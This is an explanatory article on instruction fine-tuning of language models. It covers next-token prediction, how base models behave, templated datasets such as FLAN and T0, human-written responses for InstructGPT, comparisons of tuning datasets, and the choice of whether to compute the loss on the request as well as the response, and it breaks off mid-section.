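# Instruction fine-tuning on human-written requests and responses, and how it teaches language models what a request is asking for

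## What a language model does before it is taught to follow instructions

Instruction fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, is a stage in building AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers take a language model that has learned to continue all kinds of text and train it further on written requests paired with good responses, so that it carries out new requests instead of just continuing the text. People wrote many of the first pairs. Does a model that imitates these responses learn what a person making a request is trying to achieve, or something more limited, such as which kind of text follows which? To answer that, we need to know how the model behaved before this training, because only what changed afterward is the training's effect.

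### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Frequent strings have their own token and rare ones are split into pieces, so "dog" is one token while "tiramisu" may take several.

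Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary as the next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the tokens in order, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "Add" a probability of 0.01 as the first word of a text, "the" a probability of 0.3 after "Add", and "eggs" a probability of 0.05 after "Add the". The text "Add the eggs" then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.00015.

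Training makes the model assign higher probability to real text. At each position, the training program calculates the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, about 1.2 for 0.3, and about 4.6 for 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions, to lower the loss slightly, and moves on to more text. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, has 175 billion weights (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

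This first, very large round of training is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which has learned from general text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which changes its weights. The distinction between base models and models trained to follow instructions has become less sharp in recent years, because some developers now mix instruction data into the later part of pretraining.

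To use a base model, a person supplies a prompt, which is the beginning of a text. The model produces a token, a program appends it to the prompt, and the model produces another token from the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of a document, or until the text fills the context window, which is the most text the model can process at once.

Most current language models are Transformers, a type of network in which every token position has its own long list of numbers representing that point in the text. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each list with information from other positions. In a causal model, which generates text from left to right, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model can therefore make a prediction at every position in a single pass over a training text, because no prediction can use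 the token being predicted. The restriction also means that the position of a request affects what the network computes. In "Translate into French: the dog runs", the numbers for "dog" can reflect the request. If the request comes after the sentence, the network computes the numbers for "dog" without it, and only later tokens can combine the two.

### Why one request can lead to another

A base model treats a request as the opening of a document, so it may continue the text instead of answering. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake".

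Recipes on the web usually sit under a title, with a list of ingredients below and no request above. A bare request is more likely to appear in a list of sample requests or a page of language exercises, where the next line is another sentence of the same kind. Since one request is likely to follow another, pretraining rewards a model for giving the second a high probability after the first. This argument is based on the training objective and a guess about web pages, not a count of them, but recorded outputs fit it well.

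*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the fine-tuned InstructGPT models, gives one example. OpenAI prompted GPT-3 with "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced four more requests. The first was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and the others concerned relativity, the big bang and evolution. The output is a good continuation because it keeps the wording, audience and scientific theme of the prompt, but it doesn't explain the moon landing.

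A larger model does not remove the problem. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a far bigger base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output correctly began with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar of the year 2009. The model gave the answer immediately because completing the sentence also answered the question, but it had no tendency to stop there. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through instruction tuning and further training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

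Hewitt and colleagues compared two base models, each with about seven billion weights, against instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Each model generated the most probable token at every step, and a language model judged which of the two outputs was better, with a correction for length. The base version of Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the time and that of OLMo-7B won 4.7%, where 50% would have meant equal quality. These figures cover only outputs generated this way. A base model may well give some probability to a good response but not produce it, because a different kind of text is more probable at some step.

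### Writing the start of the right document

A base model continues documents, so a user can get an answer by writing the beginning of a document in which the answer would come next. This older form of prompting worked well enough for people to build products on it.

Radford and colleagues tested whether a text cue could get GPT-2 to summarise news articles. After each article they added "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which writers on the web often put before a summary. They let the model generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. On an average of ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, GPT-2 scored 21.4 with the cue and 15.0 without it. The cue changed what the model did but did not make it a good summariser, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

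For translation, Radford and colleagues wrote out pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ended the prompt with a new English sentence and an equals sign. The model's French translations were poor, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution from an automatically built dictionary. The researchers were surprised that it could translate into French at all, because they had removed non-English pages from the training data and found only about 10 megabytes of French in what was left. But English pages sometimes contain translations, such as when a writer quotes a French saying and then gives its meaning. The researchers had speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks from such passages because doing the task helps to predict the text.

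With GPT-3, putting solved examples in the prompt became standard. Brown and colleagues distinguished three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt holds only a description of the task, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from the description alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The gap was wider on some other tasks, such as reading comprehension. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this is because a prompt without examples may look too little like anything in the pretraining text. Brown and colleagues also point out that a description alone can be ambiguous, even to a person. A request for "a table of world records for the 200m dash" doesn't specify which columns the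 table should have, but an example would show them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) gives schematic examples of the prompts customers sent to GPT-3. One is a passage followed by "I summarized the above as:". Another is a numbered list of baby names, with Alfred and Theo filled in and the third line empty. A third gives an ungrammatical sentence and its correction, then a second ungrammatical sentence and a label with the correction left blank. In each case, the text the customer wanted is the most likely continuation of the prompt. Plain instructions were so uncommon among the prompts GPT-3 received that OpenAI had to ask its annotators, the people it hired to write and judge training data, to write some.

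This kind of prompting takes skill. The user has to think of a document that would contain the answer, use part of the context window for examples (GPT-3's held 2,048 tokens), and cut the output where the answer ends. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a fair baseline for their own models, so two of them competed, each spending an hour looking for text to place before a request that would put GPT-3 into an "instruction-following mode". Annotators liked GPT-3's outputs considerably better with the winning text than without it, and liked the outputs of a GPT-3 fine-tuned on written responses even more.

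### What counts as instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is the supervised fine-tuning of a base model on pairs of requests and responses. "Supervised" means that every training example includes the output to imitate. Each request comes with any text it applies to, and the requests must cover many kinds of task. Wei and colleagues, who used the term for their model FLAN, trained a base model of 137 billion weights on more than 60 existing datasets, whose entries they reworded as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues used responses that annotators had written for the purpose. Training on pairs written by another language model also counts as instruction tuning.

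Instruction fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, usually computed on the response alone, but the text is different. In the new text, a request for a recipe is regularly followed by a recipe rather than another request. If base models struggle because requests differ from ordinary documents, fine-tuning should help most where they differ most, and Wei and colleagues found roughly that. Their fine-tuned model, FLAN, did much better than its base model at translation and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of them already framed as sentences to complete, it did better on only three.

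Fine-tuning on a single task is easy to confuse with instruction tuning because both change a model's weights using inputs paired with correct outputs. According to Brown and colleagues, single-task fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, all from the same task. A model fine-tuned only on English sentences and their French translations needs no instruction to translate, but a new task requires a new dataset. Instruction tuning trains one model on many tasks, so the model has to use the wording of each request to identify which task applies.

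Prompting with examples can look even more like instruction tuning, because a few-shot prompt may contain the same requests and responses as a tuning dataset. Brown and colleagues call this process "in-context learning", but it does not change the model's weights. The effect disappears when the examples are removed from the prompt, whereas an instruction-tuned model needs no examples in the prompt because training on them has already changed its weights. A user can also give solved examples to a tuned model.

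Preference training, which usually comes after instruction tuning, replaces demonstrations with judgements. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. They trained a second model on the rankings to score responses, then used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to shift the language model towards responses with high scores. According to Lambert, instruction tuning adjusts the prediction of each token towards one given text, while preference training uses a judgement of the whole response and can also push the model away from a bad one, which a demonstration cannot do directly.

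The name InstructGPT normally refers to the models that had been through both stages of training. Annotators preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but that figure reflects the combined effect of both stages. The intermediate model, which Ouyang and colleagues label SFT (supervised fine-tuning), shows the effect of the written responses alone.

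## How people write the instructions and the responses

The cheapest way to make instruction-response pairs is to start from work people have already done for another purpose. Researchers can add instructions to an existing dataset, or reuse the guidelines crowdworkers followed to create one. It costs more to pay people to read open-ended requests and write a good response to each.

These methods differ in whether anyone wrote the response as an answer to the request. When a researcher adds an instruction to a finished dataset, the response already exists. A crowdworker following guidelines, or an annotator answering a customer's prompt, reads the request first and has to work out what would satisfy it. If instruction tuning teaches a model what people are trying to achieve with a request, the model probably learns this from responses written this second way.

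### Templates over existing datasets

Datasets for testing language software usually contain no instructions. For example, natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and each entry in a dataset for this task has a premise, a hypothesis and a numerical label. The label is 0 if the hypothesis follows from the premise, 1 if it may or may not be true, and 2 if it contradicts the premise. A template, a fixed wording with slots for the parts of an entry, turns each entry into a request.

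*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example template "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" A second template turns the labels into "yes", "maybe" and "no". For an entry with the premise "The dog is running", the hypothesis "The dog is asleep" and the label 2, a program fills the slots and produces the request "If the dog is running is true, is it also true that the dog is asleep?" with the response "no". The English is clumsy, but the same two templates convert every entry in the dataset, so writing one sentence can produce thousands of pairs.

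For FLAN, Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. They wrote ten templates for each dataset. Even datasets in the same cluster needed their own wording, since one might hold film reviews and another Yelp reviews. Up to three of the templates reversed the task. For a dataset that pairs film reviews with verdicts, for example, a reversed template supplies the verdict and asks for a review. For each training example, a program picked one of the dataset's templates at random.

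When a question has a fixed set of answers, a model may divide its probability among the many ways to say yes, so that "yes" looks less likely than it should. Wei and colleagues therefore added the word "OPTIONS" and a list of the permitted answers to each request of this type. One of their examples reads more like an exam question than something a person would type to an assistant. It gives a passage on Canadian citizenship, asks whether having a Canadian grandfather is enough, and lists "no" and "yes".

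Webson and colleagues did similar work for a model called T0, but invited other researchers to write the templates. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions took part, and the collection grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should be able to understand the request. The organisers removed templates that required counting or position numbers, so when the answer to a question is a phrase in a passage, the response is the phrase, not its location. They encouraged variety, including reversed tasks such as writing a document from its summary, so that the model would not depend on one exact wording.

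### What templated data achieved

Tuning a model on one sentiment dataset and testing it on another hardly tests it on a new task. Wei and colleagues therefore held out whole task clusters. To test natural language inference, they tuned a model on the other clusters, excluding paraphrase data, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to judging whether one follows from the other. They tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested.

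FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had solved examples in the prompt. It still beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets when only GPT-3 was given solved examples. These counts use the template that did best on a small development set, and the choice of template can change the score a lot. On one inference test with only 56 items, FLAN scored 83.9% with the selected template but averaged 64.1% across all templates. Webson and colleagues used a stricter method, taking the median score over all their templates. T0, which has 11 billion weights, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

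FLAN's base model could not use the instructions written for FLAN. Given "The dog runs." and a request to translate the sentence into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Wei and colleagues therefore tested it with the document-like prompts designed for GPT-3. On English-to-French translation, it scored 11.2 BLEU without solved examples and 31.5 with five. BLEU compares the wording of a translation with a reference. FLAN averaged 32.9 from an instruction alone, with translation left out of its tuning data. For this task, tuning enabled the model to translate on request, but its score was only slightly higher than the base model could already reach with five examples.

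Models performed better when tuned on a wider variety of tasks. Wei and colleagues held out three clusters of tasks and tuned models on between one and seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved performance by almost 10% on average.

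Extra templates, by contrast, made almost no difference. This surprised Wei and colleagues, who had written ten per dataset to keep the model from relying on any particular wording. They suggest that very large models may not easily overfit to a single task. But in the much smaller model that Webson and colleagues used, more templates per dataset raised the median score and reduced the variation between wordings. Model size could explain the different results, but the two projects also used different architectures and data.

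In the FLAN study, Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion weights. Tuning improved the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion weights, on held-out tasks, but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Eight billion is not a general threshold, since in the comparison by Hewitt and colleagues, tuned models with about seven billion weights gave far better responses than their base versions. That comparison measured the quality of open-ended responses, whereas the held-out tasks in FLAN's size experiment were mostly questions with short or fixed answers.

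These scores don't show why templates help. FLAN did much worse on held-out tasks when Wei and colleagues left the instructions out of its tuning data, so the wording contributed something. But Webson and colleagues say they take no position on whether models come to understand the templates as instructions, and they point to earlier work that cast doubt on it.

### Guidelines written for crowdworkers

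FLAN's instructions are typically a single sentence, which is rarely enough to get consistent work from crowdworkers. Researchers who hire them to build a dataset write longer guidelines that explain the task, warn about common mistakes and show good and bad examples. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) realised that these guidelines could serve as instructions for a model.

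Mishra and colleagues obtained the guidelines for nine datasets from the researchers who had created them. Some guidelines described long procedures, including one with 19 steps, so the team split them into tasks that could stand alone. The guidelines for one reading-comprehension dataset became two tasks, writing a question about a paragraph and answering a question about it. The resulting collection, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 entries.

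Every task has a title, a one-sentence prompt, a fuller definition, a list of things to avoid and points that need special care. Tasks average 4.9 good examples and 2.2 bad ones, with reasons why each is good or bad and suggestions for repairing the bad ones. Mishra and colleagues corrected errors, cut repetition and wrote many of the missing bad examples and reasons themselves, which took roughly 5 to 34 hours per task. People who had not worked on the collection answered 240 entries with more than 96% accuracy, so the instructions were clear enough for a human reader.

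Mishra and colleagues also give a compact definition of what a model has to do. From the instruction $I_t$ for task $t$ and an input $x$, it has to produce the output $y$:

$$M(I_t, x) = y$$

The test uses tasks that were not in the training data, so the model has to work out the task from $I_t$. Mishra and colleagues trained BART, a small model with about 140 million weights, with and without the instructions. The version with instructions did 19% better on unseen tasks. It also improved as the number of training tasks grew, while the version without instructions did not. This experiment compares two fine-tuned models, whereas FLAN compared tuned models with their bases, so it does not contradict FLAN's result for small models. BART still performed far below the level Mishra and colleagues estimated was possible.

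These guidelines list things to avoid and explain why, so a reader can tell what the researchers wanted from the data and which plausible answers would have been useless to them. FLAN's short templates mostly lack this information. The researchers wrote the guidelines before the data existed, and crowdworkers tried to follow them. The responses are therefore attempts to satisfy a written request, although the request came from a researcher building a dataset and not from someone who needed the answer.

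*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to more than 1,600 tasks, with contributors from about 20 institutions. According to *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023), the English part has 876 tasks. The standard test uses 119 of them, covering 12 task types, and leaves the other 757, from 60 other task types, for training.

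### Responses written for open requests

Customers may ask for things that typical test datasets don't contain, such as a short story about a bear at the beach. To cover these requests, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write responses. They hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data.

Applicants first took a screening test. The researchers checked how often applicants agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which of several model outputs was best. They also graded the applicants' responses to delicate prompts on a seven-point scale. Finally, they asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and an average grade of six, but treated neither as a strict cutoff.

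The annotators wrote three kinds of prompt. For "plain" prompts they could invent any task, as long as the collection stayed varied. For "few-shot" prompts they wrote one instruction and several inputs with their responses, such as a request to label the sentiment of a tweet, followed by several tweets and their labels. For "user-based" prompts they started from the uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. A separate annotator first rewrote those applications as vague descriptions to protect the applicants' privacy.

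The first model tuned on this material was good enough for customers to type ordinary requests into it, and OpenAI then collected prompts from those who tried it on a public test page. The final training set for supervised fine-tuning held 11,295 prompts from annotators and 1,430 from customers. The annotators wrote fewer than 11,295 different instructions, because the researchers could make several training examples from one instruction. If an instruction came with five labelled tweets, for example, they could make five training examples, each with a different tweet to label and the other four shown as solved examples. This probably helps explain why the responses to annotators' prompts were so short, with a median of 18 tokens, compared with 39 for responses to customers' prompts.

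Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to infer what the user wanted as best they could, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Annotators had only the prompt, so they could misread what its writer wanted. Skipping unclear prompts probably removed many cases in which the best response would have been to ask what the user meant, so a model had fewer examples of when to ask. At this stage, annotators were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and avoiding harm, but OpenAI reversed that order when the annotators later judged the finished models.

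The guidelines for that later judging show what OpenAI meant by following a user's intention. A good output answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. It also contains no invented context unless the task calls for it. For example, a reply to a supplied email should not include a made-up excuse that the sender is busy this week, but an email to Socrates can include whatever made-up context it needs.

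### Two pairs written out

Ouyang and colleagues wrote sample prompts to illustrate customers' requests, including one for a summary and one for a translation. The table shows these two prompts, each with an invented input and the kind of response an annotator might write.

| | Summarising | Translating |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Summarize this for a second-grade student: | Translate this sentence to Spanish: |
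| Input | The town council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane footbridge until April, after engineers found rot in two support beams. Repairs will cost $240,000, which the council will take from its road budget. Pupils at Mill Lane Primary will have to walk by way of Station Road, which adds about ten minutes. | Can you send me the report by Friday? |
| Response | The bridge on Mill Lane is closed because some of the wood is rotten and it isn't safe to walk on. Workers will fix it by spring. Until then, some children will have to take a longer way to school. | ¿Puedes enviarme el informe para el viernes? |

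The request for a summary specifies the audience but not the length, so the annotator has to choose a length and settles on three sentences. The annotator changes "support beams" to "some of the wood" because a seven-year-old may not know what a support beam is. The annotator leaves out the vote, the cost and the road budget, although they might be the most important facts in a summary for a taxpayer, and keeps the walk to school because it affects the reader. The annotator also adds that the bridge is unsafe, which isn't in the input, because a child might not see why rot matters without being told.

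The translation leaves the writer less freedom but still involves choices. "Puedes" suits a colleague or friend, while "puede" is more polite and might suit a client. "Informe" is the usual word for a report in Spain, but many Latin American readers would expect "reporte". "Para el viernes" allows the report to arrive on Friday, while "antes del viernes" requires it sooner. The English sentence determines only the last of these choices.

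The response also translates the question without answering it. The input is itself a request, and a model that responded to whatever request came last might reply that it has no report to send. The annotator understands that the sentence is there to be translated, and adds no greeting, explanation or list of alternatives. The training pair includes the resulting translation but no explanation of these decisions.

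A few of the real pairs Ouyang and colleagues published show how much can depend on such decisions. One asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The annotator listed nine ingredients, with no amounts or cooking steps, and left out the zucchini pulp that the recipe mentions separately, since anyone who buys a zucchini gets the pulp too. InstructGPT's output for the same prompt began with baking instructions, then listed ingredients with invented amounts, including a cup of finely chopped zucchini pulp. This is only one output, but it has the form of a shopping list without reflecting how a shopper would use it.

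The annotators were not always careful. One had to find a negative trend in a news article about employment and wrote that jobless claims had risen from 860,000 to 870,000, though the article gave the first figure as 866,000. Another's answer to a question marked "ELI5", short for "explain like I'm 5", mentioned the glottis, the vagus nerve and cortisol. The annotator may have ignored the label, or may have judged that an adult was asking, since online it often just means "explain simply". Training treats both responses as correct.

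### Templated data against written responses

To compare the two approaches, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN's and T0's data, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, annotators preferred InstructGPT's output to the FLAN-tuned model's 78% of the time and to the T0-tuned model's 79% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. First, public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to make public datasets as varied as the texts and topics that customers bring.

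The supervised model, SFT, is a fairer comparison than InstructGPT, which had also been through preference training. The FLAN-tuned model won 29.8% of the time against SFT, and the T0-tuned model won 26.8%. Annotators usually chose SFT, although Ouyang and colleagues describe the other two models as slightly worse. The result is striking because SFT learned from fewer than 13,000 prompts.

SFT had an advantage, however, because the test prompts came from the same source as many of the prompts OpenAI collected, though from different customers, and the judges included people from the team that had written SFT's training responses. The comparison shows that written responses prepared a model better for these customers and judges, but the result might be different on a set of exam questions.

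Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, found such a difference when they tuned the same base model, LLaMA 13B, separately on each of a dozen datasets. The table shows some of their results. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. The last column shows how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a model's response to an open-ended request to one from Davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model.

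| Tuning data | Source of the responses | Pairs or conversations | Average response, in tokens | MMLU score | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 42.3% | not tested |
| FLAN V2, FLAN's successor | existing datasets | 100,000 | 31.2 | 50.6% | 3.2% |
| Dolly | people | 15,011 | 91.3 | 45.6% | 13.7% |
| OpenAssistant | people | 34,795 | 212.5 | 43.3% | 58.1% |
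| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 52,002 | 64.6 | 45.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 161.8 | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | various chatbots | 168,864 | 357.8 | 49.3% | 70.5% |

FLAN V2 helped the most on exam questions and the least on open-ended requests, while OpenAssistant did almost the reverse. The last column needs some caution because datasets with longer responses generally scored higher in it. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences correlated strongly with the number of different tokens in a response, so part of the advantage may come from length and variety alone. Even so, a model tuned on answers of a few words will probably answer just as briefly, which doesn't help someone who wants a cover letter.

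### Who writes the pairs now

Dolly and OpenAssistant, both released in 2023, were attempts to make written responses public. Databricks, a data company, produced Dolly from scratch, while OpenAssistant, organised by the German non-profit LAION, relied on volunteers. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, report that more than 13,000 people contributed to OpenAssistant in 35 languages, though half of the material was in English. Of these contributors, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Among the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Since a response depends on what its writer takes a request to mean, the choice of writers can affect how a model learns to interpret requests.

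Human writing is hardest to replace in languages with little existing material. Ziems and colleagues cite Aya, Cohere's multilingual collection, as a case in which people wrote templates from scratch for this reason.

For other datasets, models began to write the responses. To make Alpaca, Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model generate instructions and responses, then tuned a smaller model on them. GPT4-Alpaca used the same number of pairs, but with responses from GPT-4. The share of comparisons won rose from 21.9% for Alpaca to 63.1% for GPT4-Alpaca, although GPT-4 also judged the comparisons. People wrote the requests in ShareGPT while using chatbots, then shared the conversations.

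Wang and colleagues also tested whether adding model-written data to human-made data improved results. They tuned LLaMA 13B on a mixture of FLAN V2, Dolly, OpenAssistant and a set of worked reasoning examples, and then on the same mixture plus three datasets with responses from OpenAI models. The average score across six tests rose from 39.2 to 45.2. The gain came mostly from open-ended requests and programming, while the MMLU score fell slightly.

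By 2026, people wrote only a minority of new instruction datasets entirely by hand. Ziems and colleagues state that writing them this way is not the norm because it takes so much labour, that much of the process is now automatic, and that the use of model-written data is growing. The examples in their survey are mostly public datasets, several of them a few years old, so it is weaker evidence about what companies pay people to write for commercial assistants.

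Model-written pairs still depend on human writing, but less directly. The model that wrote Alpaca's responses had itself been instruction-tuned, so those responses could pass on to the new model decisions that people had made about length, audience and relevance. However, no person read each new request and worked out what it was asking for.

People also still write the rules and judge the results. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model uses principles that people wrote to criticise and revise its own responses. In other projects, people choose between responses. About 15,000 participants in five countries did this for one Meta dataset. A person choosing between two responses doesn't have to write the answer, but still has to decide what the request was for.

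## Turning pairs into training text and mixing them with other data

A language model can only train on a request and its response as a single sequence of tokens, so developers have to join the two, mark the boundary between them and decide which tokens count towards the loss. They also choose how often each dataset appears in training and whether to add text that contains no requests. These choices limit what the model can learn from the pairs, because training only adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

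### One pair as training text

One of the examples from Wei and colleagues pairs the request "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" with the response "Le chien court." Most developers today would put this pair into a chat format, which uses special tokens to show who wrote each part. One marker before the request opens the user's turn, another before the response opens the assistant's turn, and an end-of-sequence token follows the response.

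The markers are separate entries in the model's vocabulary, so ordinary text doesn't normally contain them. When someone uses the model, a program puts the same markers around the typed message, and the model continues from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. After training, a response is the likely continuation at that point, much as a summary was after "TL;DR:". In longer conversations, the markers also separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

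FLAN used a simpler format, with only an end-of-sequence token between the request and the response. Either kind of boundary works, but the model has to learn it. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company Upstage, lists both instruction following and correct use of the chat format among the things that supervised fine-tuning teaches.

Base models tend to keep writing after they have answered, and the token at the end of the response helps correct this. If that token counts towards the loss, training raises its probability at the point where a response is complete. The model also learns from the token's position how long responses usually are, which ranges from a few words in some datasets to several paragraphs in others.

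Many pairs are much shorter than the sequences a model can process. Chips work most efficiently on sequences of equal length, so a program would have to pad each short pair with meaningless tokens. Packing avoids this by placing several pairs end to end in one sequence. The sample settings in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) use sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, enough for about 100 pairs of 40 tokens each. Unless the developer blocks attention between pairs, the model can draw on unrelated pairs that come earlier in the same sequence.

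Wei and colleagues packed FLAN's data and trained for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, about 246 million tokens altogether. The base model's pretraining text contained 2.49 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as many.

### The loss on the response

Developers usually calculate the loss on the response tokens only, a practice called loss masking. For an instruction $I$, an input $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the loss is

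$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid I, x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose "Le chien court." consists of three tokens, "Le", "chien" and "court.", ignoring the end token. Before tuning, the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Their losses are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.92, a total of 3.22 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If tuning raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the total loss falls to 0.43 nats, and the probability of the whole translation rises from 0.04 to about 0.65.

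The network computes these probabilities from a score it gives every token in the vocabulary. Each training step pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability, according to the formula in Han, Song and Park (2026), *A Deafening Silence*. When "Le" has a probability of 0.2, the push up is 0.8, and once its probability reaches 0.8, the push is only 0.2. If the model gave "The" a probability of 0.3, predicting more English, the push down on that score is 0.3. The model therefore changes most where its predictions differ most from the written response.

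During training, the earlier tokens always come from the pair. The model predicts "chien" after "Le" even if it would have started with another word, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

To mask the request, a program typically gives each token in the request the label −100, so the loss calculation skips it. The request still affects what the model learns. The prediction of "Le" can draw on the words "to French" through attention, so a training step also adjusts the weights that process those words. Masking only stops the model from being trained to predict that a user would write "to French".

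Developers must also choose how to combine the losses of different pairs. Suppose a batch holds a three-token translation and a 300-token essay. If the program averages the loss within each response and then across responses, as the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests, the two responses count equally. If it averages over all 303 tokens, the translation gets about 1% of the weight. The program can also add up the token losses without dividing. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that Open-Instruct, a widely used training program from the Allen Institute for AI, does this by default, although averaging is more common.

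A lower loss doesn't always mean better responses. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. After the first epoch, the loss on pairs outside the training set began to rise, but annotators' ratings of the outputs kept improving. The loss measures how closely the model predicts one particular response, but a user might be just as happy with a different one.

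### Training on the request as well

Masking the request may not be the best choice. When a long request has a one-word answer, the model has only that word to learn from. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried calculating the loss on both the request and the response, leaving out only the markers of the chat format. They tuned Llama-2-7B on seven datasets and tested it on 18 standard tasks and on open-ended requests.

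The table shows results for three of these datasets. LIMA is a small, hand-picked collection. "Dolly selection" is a subset of Dolly that a language model rated highly, and "FLAN and Dolly selection" is a set that other researchers picked from FLAN V2 and Dolly. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's response to one from Davinci-003.

| Tuning data | Pairs | 18 tasks, loss on response only | 18 tasks, loss on both | Preferred, loss on response only | Preferred, loss on both |
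|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1% | 32.9% |
| Dolly selection | 9,229 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| FLAN and Dolly selection | 13,533 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4% | 9.8% |

Including the request more than doubled the preference rate in the last row, but from a very low starting point. Shi and colleagues found that including it helped most when requests were long and responses short. The benefit was larger for a dataset of questions about scientific papers, where requests were on average 24.7 times as long as responses, than for Tülu V2, a mixed dataset whose requests were about half as long as its responses. In an experiment that kept requests about ten times as long as responses, including the request also helped more when there were fewer pairs. A small dataset wasn't enough by itself, since LIMA had the fewest pairs and its preference rate didn't improve.

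Shi and colleagues think that computing the loss on the request as well as the response reduces overfitting, in which a model fits the details of its training examples at the expense of new ones. When tuned on LIMA, the model trained on both requests and responses had a slightly higher loss on LIMA's own responses than the model trained on responses alone (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on responses from Tülu V2 (1.17 against 1.32). Its outputs also copied less wording from the training responses. These results fit their explanation, because short answers are easy to memorise and predicting the request gives the model something else to learn.

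Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, asked whether something between full loss and no loss would work better. They gave request tokens a weight $\lambda_p$ and response tokens a weight $\lambda_r$:

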